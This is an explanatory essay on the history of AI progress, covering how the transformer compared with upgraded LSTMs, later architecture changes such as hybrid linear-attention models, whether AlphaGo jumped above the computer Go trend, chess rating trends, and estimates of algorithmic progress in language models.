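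Vaswani and colleagues compare types of layer by how their computing requirements and path lengths grow with the length of the text, n, and the width of the layer, w. For convolutions, k is the width of the filter, and the path length is for filters that skip positions.

| Layer | Operations | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² × w | constant | constant |
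| Recurrent | n × w² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k × n × w² | constant | log n, base k |

For a sentence of 50 tokens and a width of 512, self-attention needs roughly a tenth of the operations of a recurrent layer. For 100,000 tokens and a width of 5,000, it needs about 20 times as many. Self-attention was therefore efficient for translating single sentences, but the number of operations became a problem once developers wanted models to read whole books. Much of the later work on the transformer has been aimed at reducing it.

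### What the 2017 experiments found

The larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English–German translation, two points above the best earlier result, which came from an *ensemble* (several models working together). On English–French, its score is 41.8 in the paper's abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. The best earlier ensemble scored 41.3.

The savings in training compute were more striking. The smaller transformer beat every earlier English–German system after training for 12 hours on eight GPUs. This took an estimated 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, about a third of what a single ConvS2S model had used. On English–French, the larger transformer used about a sixth of the compute of Google's LSTM system.

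Vaswani and colleagues also varied the smaller model one piece at a time. The unchanged model scored 25.8 on their development data.

| Change | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Learned positions instead of sine and cosine | 25.7 |
| 32 heads instead of 8 | 25.4 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 |
| Keys with 16 entries instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| 1 head instead of 8 | 24.9 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| 2 layers instead of 6 | 23.7 |

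*Dropout* switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one of them. *Label smoothing* trains a model to be slightly less than certain of the right answer. Neither technique was new, but removing dropout did more damage than reducing the model to one attention head, which removed one of the design's new features. None of these tests put a recurrent network back, so they don't show how much the paper's main idea contributed.

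### An LSTM with the transformer's techniques

Ten months later another team at Google, including Niki Parmar and Llion Jones from the transformer project, ran something closer to that missing test. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) noted that new architectures arrive with a "bag of tricks" for training them, which makes it hard to know what caused an improvement. They added multi-head attention, layer normalization, label smoothing and a training schedule with a gradual start to Google's 2016 LSTM system, which already had attention. They also rearranged its layers and changed how its GPUs worked together. They trained the new models in the same software on the same data, and took the old system's scores from its paper.

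| Model | English–French BLEU | English–German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 LSTM system | 38.95 | 24.67 |
| Transformer, larger version | 40.73 | 27.94 |
| Upgraded LSTM system (RNMT+) | 41.00 | 28.49 |

The upgraded LSTM scored slightly higher than the transformer on both language pairs. Chen and colleagues then removed the techniques one at a time on English–French. Going back to a single attention head lowered the LSTM's score by 0.6 points and the transformer's by 0.9. Removing label smoothing lowered them by 0.7 and 0.2, respectively. Without layer normalization, neither model could finish training.

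Most of the transformer's lead in translation quality did not depend on giving up recurrence. Some of the credit still belongs to the 2017 paper, which introduced multi-head attention, but other techniques were older and LSTM researchers could have adopted them sooner.

The upgraded LSTM trained more slowly than the transformer, even though it needed about 10% fewer operations per sentence and had almost the same number of parameters. Each GPU got through 30 training examples a second with the LSTM and 50 with the transformer. To finish training on English–French in the same five days, Chen and colleagues gave the LSTM 32 GPUs and the transformer 16. The LSTM was slower largely because it has to carry out its steps in sequence, which a count of operations doesn't reflect.

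Translating single sentences is also an easy test for an LSTM, because a sentence is short and the LSTM has relatively little to remember and few steps to run in sequence. The result can't be extended to large language models reading long documents, where the transformer's advantage appears to be much larger.

Chen and colleagues got their best scores by combining the transformer and the LSTM. On English–French, a transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder scored 41.12, beating both pure models. Stacking transformer layers on top of a trained LSTM encoder scored 41.67. That version could leave out the sine and cosine patterns because the LSTM layers already supplied the word order.

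### What has changed since 2017

The original transformer had an encoder and a decoder. Since OpenAI's first GPT in 2018, most large language models have used a single stack of layers that predicts the next token. The table below lists the main changes inside the layers. Its "compute" label also covers changes that give better predictions for the same number of operations.

| Change | What it does | Main benefit |
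|---|---|---|
| Earlier normalization | Normalizes the input of each sub-layer instead of the sum of its input and output | Stable training |
| Gated activations | Multiply two versions of the input inside the feed-forward network, so that one controls how much of the other passes | Compute |
| Rotary positions | Rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position | Compute |
| Grouped-query attention | Lets several heads share one set of keys and values | Memory |
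| Latent attention | Stores keys and values in compressed form | Memory |
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token through a few of many feed-forward networks | Compute |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention in blocks, without storing the full table of weights | Memory and running time |

Developers began moving normalization earlier almost at once. Google's public code already did so when Chen and colleagues ran their tests, and they found that the order of operations strongly affected the results. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) offered an explanation. In the original arrangement, gradients near the output are large at the start of training, so the first adjustments have to be very small. With earlier normalization, developers can skip this precaution. However, the change may make the final results worse, since *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) reports that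 the original arrangement usually performs better when training succeeds.

When gated activations were introduced, nobody understood why they worked. Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's designers, tested several kinds in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) and credited their success to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces the early success of gating to the LSTM. Most layers of a modern transformer therefore use one of the LSTM's main ideas, although the gates no longer control a memory.

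*Translution* (2025) explains that with rotary position embeddings, the positional part of an attention score depends only on the distance between two tokens. The same query and key match as well at positions 5 and 7 as at positions 105 and 107. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls the method a core component of modern transformers for text, images and 3D data.

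The memory savings matter most when a trained model generates text. The model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a *cache* to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, where each key and value has 128 two-byte entries, every token adds about half a megabyte to the cache. A text of 100,000 tokens takes 52 gigabytes.

Grouped-query attention, described in *GQA* (2023), would cut this to 13 gigabytes if every four heads shared one set of keys and values. Most modern language models use it, according to *HydraHead* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek instead used latent attention, which stores one short, compressed list of numbers per token. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that sharing keys and values performs worse than giving each head its own, while the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024)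 describes latent attention as performing about as well as attention with separate keys and values for each head.

The modern form of mixture of experts is older than the transformer. Shazeer and others had used it in LSTM models by early 2017, and one of those models had the best single-model score for English–German translation before the transformer. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes DeepSeek's version, in which a small learned network picks a few "experts" for each token. This saves compute but not memory, since all the experts have to be available.

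FlashAttention reduces slow transfers between a GPU's main memory and its processors without changing the result of the calculation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts its speed-up at about threefold for some training setups and less for others.

All of these are incremental design improvements. Measuring them by their compute-equivalent gain in training would undervalue several of them. Grouped-query and latent attention do little to lower the loss a model reaches with a given amount of training compute, but they make it practical to run the model on long texts.

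### Recurrent layers that train in parallel

Smaller caches help, but full attention still needs more memory and computation with every token. A recurrent network avoids this because its memory stays the same size. Since about 2020, researchers have worked on recurrent layers that train faster than the LSTM.

Their main trick is to compute the gates from the current token alone, without the previous hidden state. The update of the memory then has the form

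c_t = a_t × c_(t−1) + b_t

where the model can calculate every a and b in advance. Two such updates in a row combine into one of the same form:

c_2 = (a_2 × a_1) × c_0 + (a_2 × b_1 + b_2)

A GPU can merge all neighbouring pairs of updates at the same time, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This way it processes 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. *State-space models* such as Mamba, from 2023, use updates that can be merged like this.

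Hochreiter's group returned to the LSTM in 2024 with xLSTM, which has a larger memory and a type of layer that trains in parallel. In October 2025 the group published scaling laws for xLSTM models of up to 7 billion parameters. It found that xLSTM scaled better than transformers in typical conditions, and that the advantage grew with the length of the text. If that held for much larger models, xLSTM would be a serious challenge to the transformer, but developers have been slow to adopt it. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* listed 102 models in September 2026, one of which was an xLSTM.

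*Linear attention* has had more success. Dborin (2026), in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*, derives it from ordinary attention in a few steps. Without the softmax, the output for a query q is the sum of all earlier values v, each multiplied by the match between q and its key k. The order of multiplication can then change:

Σ v_i (k_i · q) = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q

The bracket on the right is a matrix of fixed size. The model can update it after each token and discard the individual keys and values, so attention without softmax is a recurrent network.

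This plain version is a poor memory because it only adds. If the model stores the value 3 under some key and later stores 5 under the same key, it reads back 8. DeltaNet, the next version, first reads the value stored under the key and then adds only the difference between that and the new value. In this example it adds 2 and reads back 5. Gated DeltaNet also lets old content fade at a rate that depends on the current token, much like an LSTM's forget gate. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sets a separate fading rate for each entry of the key. Designers who began with attention have thus arrived at something close to the LSTM's cell, but one that GPUs can train quickly.

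### Models that mix attention with recurrence

A memory of fixed size still has to discard some information. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) notes that purely linear models may be less able than full attention to find exact details far back in a text. Developers therefore build *hybrids*, in which most layers are recurrent and a minority keep full attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the layout of several released model families, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, describes a newer one.

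| Open-weight models | Recurrent layers | Recurrent layers per full-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI) | Kimi Delta Attention | about 3 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Olmicro (Ai2) | Gated DeltaNet | 4 |
| Zamba2 (Zyphra) | Mamba-2 | mostly recurrent; attention layers share parameters |

Large models use this approach too. The largest Qwen3.5 model in that comparison has 397 billion parameters and 60 layers, 15 of them with full attention. Dborin, whose company Doubleword runs open models for customers, wrote in July 2026 that the latest Qwen and Kimi families use layers from the DeltaNet line.

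The best direct evidence for hybrids comes from Moonshot AI. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) compares a hybrid with a model that uses latent attention in every layer, both trained with the same recipe. The hybrid has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. It did better on all the tasks in the comparison, needed up to 75% less cache, and generated text up to six times as fast when the text was a million tokens long. The cache saving is expected, because three quarters of the layers no longer need a cache. The higher quality is more surprising, and the evidence for it is a developer's test of its own design at one size.

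Olmicro's results are harder to interpret. Its largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, roughly matches the similar-sized SmolLM3 after training on less than half as many tokens. But the two models also differ in their data and other parts of their recipes, so the hybrid design may explain little of the difference in training tokens. Chen and colleagues set out to solve the same problem in 2018.

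Researchers building hybrids have also rediscovered one of that team's findings. Olmicro has no separate signal for word order. *FG²-GDN* (2026), which tests a further refinement of Gated DeltaNet, follows Kimi Linear in removing rotary position encoding from the attention layers and relying on the recurrent layers to track word order.

### Replacement by layers

Hybrid attention models replace parts of the transformer piece by piece. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* describes a method that starts from a transformer and converts some of its layers to linear attention. The difficulty is choosing which layers should keep full attention. If 10 of 40 layers keep it, there are about 848 million possible choices. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) addresses the same problem.

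Both kinds of layer fit the same formula:

output = x + Mixer(normalize(x))

The mixer moves information between positions, and it can be full attention or a recurrent update. The residual connection, the normalization and the feed-forward network that follows can stay as they are. An engineer can therefore try a rival to attention in one layer, and lose very little if it doesn't work, without having to commit to an entirely new architecture the way Google's team did in 2017.

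Hybrids are a large incremental improvement, rather than a paradigm shift in design, if the transformer's central idea was a deep stack of uniform blocks that trains on all positions at once. They preserve that idea completely. If the central idea was instead that attention can do without recurrence, Qwen3.5 has abandoned it in three quarters of its layers. The first reading fits the evidence better, because recurrent layers became competitive only after researchers had removed the sequential dependence that held back the LSTM.

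Full attention is still needed, since even Olmicro uses it in a fifth of its layers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the detailed designs of their strongest models, so how far they have moved away from full attention is unknown.

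## Was AlphaGo a jump above the trend?

Most parts of the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui had appeared in earlier work, yet it was far stronger than other Go programs. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* reports that a single-machine version won 494 of 495 games in a tournament against them. Whether this was a jump above the trend depends on how fast Go programs had been improving and how much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware.

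### One stone a year

Go players often measure differences in strength in *stones*. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and each extra stone makes up for a gap of about one amateur rank. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu, then continue upwards from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale with much smaller steps. DeepMind equates one amateur dan with about 230 Elo points.

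In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace (2013) collected several records of computer Go and found that programs had improved by about one stone a year. One record comes from the Ing Cup, a competition whose winning program played strong teenagers with a large handicap. Until 2000, the handicap that programs needed fell by slightly less than a stone a year, but unevenly, dropping from 17 stones to 13 in one year and not changing during another three. From 2009, Zen, one of the best programs, gained close to one dan a year on KGS, an online server where programs play people.

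These data are rough. Owners ran their programs on whatever hardware they had, and often brought faster machines to important tournaments. Ranks from before programs played online are partly guesswork.

Progress may also have slowed after 2012. According to the list of matches on computer-go.info, Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with a four-stone handicap in March 2012. Three years later Chikun Cho, also 9 dan, lost to the program DolBaram at four stones but beat Crazy Stone at three. Brundage noticed a similar slowdown in the highest ranks on KGS. A few games are weak evidence, but if the trend was flatter, AlphaGo was even more years ahead of it.

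### The programs just before AlphaGo

In DeepMind's tournament, Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 and Zen 1,888. Versions of both had reached 6 dan on KGS. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui ran on many machines and was rated 3,140, about 1,200 points or five amateur ranks above Crazy Stone.

DeepMind didn't compare AlphaGo with the newest rival programs. Facebook's darkforest held a rank of 3 dan on KGS with its network alone and 5 dan with tree search, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). Brundage notes that darkforest had climbed two or three ranks in a few months. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly because it had begun to use neural networks. DeepMind's comparison may therefore overstate AlphaGo's lead by about one rank, but most of the gap remains.

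### Christiano's estimate

The best-known attempt to measure the jump comes from a 2021 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual AI progress than Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo evidence against Christiano's view.

Christiano first measured progress in handicap stones. He rated the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 dan and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four or five stones higher, with one of those stones due to extra computing power during play. He counted about four years between them, which put this AlphaGo roughly on the trend. DeepMind's best later system was another eight stones stronger, and he thought it was seven to ten stones above the trend. After subtracting about three stones for computing power, he estimated that DeepMind was about six years ahead of the trend, or five if the ratings were somewhat inflated.

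Yudkowsky objected that Elo was the obvious measure. He argued that someone who converts Elo into stones afterwards could be searching for a measure that makes the result look predictable, and he asked what the history of computer chess would look like if people measured it in pawn handicaps. He also thought that going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap, and he doubted that the earlier programs had played at 5 dan under normal conditions.

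Christiano replied that by a stone he just meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of one stone a year dated from before AlphaGo. He then redid the calculation in Elo:

1. The later system was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, this is 16 years of progress.
2. It took about five years, so the system was 11 years ahead.
3. At least two of those years came from better hardware during play, which leaves at most nine.
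4. Ratings based on games between related programs exaggerate differences at the top, so he settled on seven to nine years.

He later added that his best guess was "probably 10 years", which he agreed was a lot more than five, but he gave no new calculation for it.

Christiano called the later system AlphaZero, but he linked to the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. They rate AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, which is 3,256 points above Crazy Stone's 1,929 and matches Christiano's figure. AlphaZero came two months later, and Silver and colleagues treat it as a separate system.

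The starting point should also be 2015, not 2012, because DeepMind's tournament table labels its copy of Crazy Stone as the 2015 version. If the climb from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Zero took two years instead of five, then before any subtractions AlphaGo Zero was about 14 years ahead of the trend, not 11.

The result also depends on how many Elo points a stone is worth. At DeepMind's figure of 230 points, the lead before subtractions is about 12 years. DeepMind's handicap games suggest a lower value. A four-stone handicap, which under the tournament's rules amounted to three free moves, raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points and Zen's by 525. That makes a stone worth 175 to 200 points, and at 175 the lead is almost 17 years. Subtracting Christiano's two to four years gives an overall range of about 8 to 15 years, so his final guess of ten is reasonable and his original guess of five was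 too low.

### One jump or several?

AlphaGo Zero's lead built up over several versions. The table uses Silver and colleagues' ratings for the AlphaGo versions and Christiano's old rate of 200 points a year.

| Program | Date | Elo | Gain | Years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | | |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6.1 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 3.0 |
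| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 1.6 |

None of these steps was as large as ten years of progress at the old rate. The first AlphaGo was a jump of about six years over Crazy Stone, and two years of very fast progress followed. Overall, ratings rose by about 1,600 points a year, eight times the old rate.

The ratings at the top of the table are the least reliable. They come mostly from games between versions of AlphaGo, and a program may do better against other versions of itself than against different opponents of the same strength. *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, but no human or rival program was strong enough to test a gap that large. Master's 60 wins in 60 online games against top professionals show that it was far stronger than they were, but not how much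 stronger.

Other teams reached professional level soon afterwards. In August 2016 Zen, playing without a value network or GPU, lost to the 9-dan professional Chun-Hsun Chou despite a two-stone handicap. Later that year, using GPUs, it won one of three games against Cho without a handicap. In March 2017 Zen and the Chinese program Fine Art each beat a 7-dan professional in an even game. So DeepMind's rivals took roughly a year to a year and a half to achieve a result comparable to beating Fan Hui. But they had DeepMind's paper to work from, and we don't know how long they would have taken without it.

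### How much came from hardware?

The day before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage argued that people should adjust AlphaGo's result for hardware, data and effort before calling it a breakthrough. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different machines, with two seconds per move:

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
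| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

Brundage pointed out that the one-GPU version of AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no better than the newest Zen. The largest version used far more computing power than any earlier Go program he knew of. He concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than in the headline comparison.

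He was right that hardware mattered, but the one-GPU version is a misleading baseline. Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, more than adding the next 278 GPUs and 1,872 CPUs did. A single GPU probably couldn't keep up with the 40 search threads that were sending it positions. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was about 800 points above Crazy Stone, even though DeepMind rated it with two seconds per move and Crazy Stone with five.

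Hardware alone could not have brought the older programs to AlphaGo's level. Grace found that doubling a Go program's computing power added about 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels of play. At that rate, Crazy Stone would have needed at least 12 doublings, or about 4,000 times its hardware, to gain 1,200 points. The AlphaGo that played Fan Hui had about 38 times as many CPUs as Crazy Stone, plus its GPUs. Crazy Stone didn't use GPUs, and AlphaGo had a use for them because of its neural networks. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the neural networks and how much from the hardware.

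AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, while the older version used 48, so its advantage did not come from more hardware during play. The winning version had trained for three days on 4.9 million games of self-play. The larger version that reached a rating of 5,185 trained for about 40 days on 29 million games, and a rating at a fixed time per move doesn't account for the amount of training.

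Brundage also used the hardware tests to forecast AlphaGo's rating. He extended the relationship between GPUs and Elo to about five minutes of thinking per move and got around 3,500, close to Lee Sedol's rating. He wrote that more computing time might therefore be enough for AlphaGo to match Lee, even without counting DeepMind's improvements to the program since October.

### Did anyone predict it?

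In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would surpass the best human players in four years. Brundage describes this prediction as one year off. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017, which would make the forecast two years off.

Yamashita's forecast came close partly by luck. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks an updated forecast would probably have given a later date. AlphaGo then made up for the slowdown.

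Others expected to wait much longer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs were improving by about one dan a year and suggested they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, gave a similar estimate. Michael Bowling, who had essentially solved a form of poker by computer, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take at most five years.

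So people looking at much the same history disagreed by years. One reason is that professional ranks are so close together that the distance from a strong amateur to the world champion is hard to express in stones. The surprise many experts felt is therefore weak evidence about the size of the jump.

### The chess record

Chess has much better data. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates programs through thousands of games on standard hardware. Between 1985 and 2007, the top rating on its list rose fairly smoothly, by about 50 Elo points a year.

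AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump on the SSDF rating list between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest it reports was about four years, in 2008 (the group's general overview gives slightly over five years and dates it to 2007). In 2008 the program Rybka 3 took the lead, and the SSDF also moved to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Grace found jumps at about the same time on two other rating lists that hadn't changed their hardware, so better software must explain part of the jump.

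DeepMind never released AlphaZero for testing, so the SSDF list can't show whether it was a jump. The best evidence is its 2017 match against Stockfish, in which it won 28 games and drew 72. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, or two years of progress at the old rate. Despite AlphaZero's very different design, its lead was much smaller than AlphaGo's when measured in years of progress.

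Stockfish's adoption of neural evaluation gives a cleaner comparison, because its developers could test the program with and without the network. In August 2020 they measured a gain of about 90 Elo points, slightly less than two years of progress at the old rate. They later reported gains of up to 50 points for version 16, in 2023, and up to 46 for version 17, in 2024. The two versions came out about 14 months apart, so progress was around 40 points a year, close to the old rate. Comparisons over such long periods are rough because the best programs now draw most games that start from normal openings, which narrows the rating gaps between them.

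In the 2021 debate, Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he expected the chess graph to look like. Yudkowsky guessed that it would rise a bit more steeply around Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, then level off, and then jump for DeepMind's programs. He said he had no strong opinion and that DeepMind had been aiming for generality rather than maximum strength in chess. The actual jump was small because chess programs already had good hand-written formulas for judging positions, so a neural network had less to add than in Go.

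### What a rating leaves out

An Elo rating measures results against particular opponents, and a program can have weaknesses that those opponents don't find. Computer-go.info gives an early example. In 1995 two strong young players lost to the program HandTalk after giving it a 13-stone handicap. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker amateur, gave it 20 stones and won. He may have played a weaker commercial version, but he had also spent many games learning the program's mistakes, which probably mattered more. Much stronger programs can still have such weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a leading Go program, using a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to beat KataGo.

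There are also few data points. The AlphaGo series has four rated versions, all made by one company over two years. Before AlphaGo, programs played a handful of games a year against professionals. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that the hardware ranged from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's cluster, and that the human players' ranks came from different national and online systems.

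The biggest problem is that several causes of progress arrived together. Go programmers began to consider convolutional networks in late 2014. GPUs and rented computers were becoming widely available at about the same time, and large companies started paying for teams to work on Go. We can't tell from a graph of playing strength how much each contributed, or whether DeepMind would have done as well with the same ideas and a team of two.

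### A neglected field or a large industry?

Christiano's main reply to Yudkowsky was that Go programs could improve so quickly because so few people had been trying to improve them. Grace's study supports this. Individuals or pairs wrote most of the programs she lists, including Zen and Crazy Stone, and university groups wrote the rest. A well-funded team that enters such a field can quickly find improvements that others, with the same resources, would have found years earlier.

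Christiano described his disagreement with Yudkowsky as one between "innovation" and "industry". New inventions often improve in jumps, but they usually start small and have little effect on the world. By the time a technology matters economically, many people are working on it, and their separate improvements make its progress smoother. The Wright brothers' airplane needed much more work before it was important. Christiano thought deep learning had already become an industry, so a jump in Go was weak evidence about how AI as a whole would progress.

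Yudkowsky answered that heavy investment doesn't guarantee smooth results. Even financial markets, where huge numbers of people try to anticipate every change, sometimes move abruptly. He expected world economic output to stay smooth because it is the sum of so many different activities, but he didn't expect the same of the invention of AGI. He thought it would be more like the first airplane or the atomic bomb, which could do something that earlier machines could not.

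*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, warns that each side could always find another comparison to support its view. Yudkowsky favoured AlphaGo and nuclear weapons, while Christiano favoured chess programs, computers and ships.

Go and chess fit Christiano's argument, but they are only two cases, and computer chess was not a large industry. One person wrote Houdini, the top-rated program at the time of Grace's study, and he credited the open-source programs Stockfish and IPPOLIT with many of the ideas he used. Chess may have progressed smoothly because programmers had been building on each other's work for decades, rather than because they had a lot of money. Rybka's jump in 2008 also shows that a single program could still get several years ahead.

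The argument also depends on which activity is neglected. Christiano accepted that AI systems' ability to improve AI would grow extremely fast if it developed the way AlphaZero had. He thought this unlikely because so many people would be working on the problem, and he expected AI systems that were mediocre at improving AI to come before very good ones.

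## What statistics on published language models show

There are hundreds of data points on language models, far more than on Go programs. For years researchers tested language models on the same few collections of text, and many also published each model's size and the amount of text it trained on. These records can be used to estimate how fast methods improved, separately from the growth in compute.

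### The precedent in image recognition

The simplest approach is to fix a level of performance and track how much compute it takes to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They counted the operations needed to train later networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the convolutional network that transformed image recognition in 2012. To match it, a network had to include the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

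The table shows the networks that held the record. The last column uses logarithms to divide the credit, and its figures are rounded.

| Network | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous record | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 39% |
| MobileNet (2017) | 11 | 2.6 | 25% |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 21 | 1.9 | 17% |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 25 | 1.2 | 5% |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 44 | 1.8 | 15% |

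This looks like a handful of medium-sized steps, although each network combined several ideas.

The total depends on arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. A smoother training schedule for the newer networks often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The target matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold depending on how hard the target was.

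### Fitting all the models at once

A statistical model avoids the choice of a single target. In simplified form, it is a scaling law in which compute becomes more valuable every year:

L = A × (C × g^t)^(−α)

This is the basic scaling law without the floor E. The new symbols are t, the number of years since some starting date, and g, the factor by which methods improve each year. Researchers call C × g^t the *effective compute*. If g is 3, a model trained today should match a model trained a year ago with three times as much compute. Taking logarithms gives

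ln L = ln A − α × ln C − (α × ln g) × t

This relationship is linear, so a regression can estimate how much the loss falls with compute and with time. Dividing the time slope by the compute slope gives ln g. For example, if α is 0.05 and ln L falls by 0.055 a year at constant compute, ln g is 1.1 and g is about 3.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used a version of the formula with separate terms for a model's size and its amount of training data, each with its own yearly rate of improvement. They collected more than 400 models and had enough information to use 231, of which 103 were transformers and most of the others were recurrent networks. The models' scores came from Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, and from two collections of Wikipedia articles. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model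 at a time and checking how well the rest predicted its score.

In their published paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. At that rate, compute efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

The paper's most quoted figure is a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, though later papers often give the starting year as 2012. It comes from compounding the yearly rate, so a small change in the rate changes the total a lot. Over nine years, a halving time of exactly eight months gives a gain of about 12,000-fold, while the 6.1 months from the team's preferred formula gives more than 200,000-fold. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. When they tracked two fixed levels of performance without the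 formula, they found slower progress, with halving times of about 12 and 17 months.

Over the same period, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold, so larger training runs contributed more than better methods. The team estimated each factor's share using *Shapley values*, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to compute and data, and 5–40% to better methods.

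### How much the transformer was worth

To estimate the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added a constant that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same proportion. The best fit was a reduction of 5.4%. At a loss of 3.28, the target in the NanoGPT speedrun, the same reduction would lower perplexity from about 27 to 22.

Because loss falls slowly with compute, that reduction corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. On a logarithmic scale, this is about 23% of the 22,000-fold total, or roughly two years of progress in methods. On this estimate, the transformer was the single largest known improvement, but more than three quarters of the total gain on that scale came from everything else. The first version of the paper gave a similar gain, 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

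Loss changes slowly with compute, so a small error in measured loss becomes a large error in estimated compute. On the curve where a 5.4% difference in loss corresponds to a 9.6-fold difference in compute, a 1% error in loss looks like a 50% difference in compute. The models in the data differ in how they split text into tokens and in other details of testing, which could easily shift the loss by 1%.

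### Did language benchmarks jump in 2017?

Benchmark records offer evidence that doesn't depend on a fitted formula, and several people who expect gradual AI progress have pointed out that the records show no jump. On Penn Treebank, the best perplexity improved fairly smoothly from at least 2014 and kept improving at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer language models came out.

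In the 2025 dispute over *A Bear Case*, one reader made a similar argument from a graph of perplexity over time. At most, the graph showed progress speeding up to less than twice the rate at which the best LSTMs had improved up to 2016. Even that speedup might not be real, because the graph switches to a different way of measuring perplexity at about the same time.

Such a switch can easily create a bend. Splitting text into smaller tokens makes each token easier to predict, so perplexities per token and per word aren't comparable. A model also predicts better if the test gives it more of the preceding text. Ho and colleagues note that this may help transformers more than recurrent networks and that they did not control for it. They also warn that researchers may have adopted more favourable test procedures over time.

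Even a change as important as the transformer can fail to produce a visible jump when the overall trend is steep. If methods improved about threefold a year and compute grew fourfold, effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. A one-time 9.6-fold gain would then equal slightly less than one year of total progress, which would be hard to see in a noisy record. To count as a ten-year discontinuity under AI Impacts' definition, a new design would have had to be worth 12^10, or about 60 billion, times the compute.

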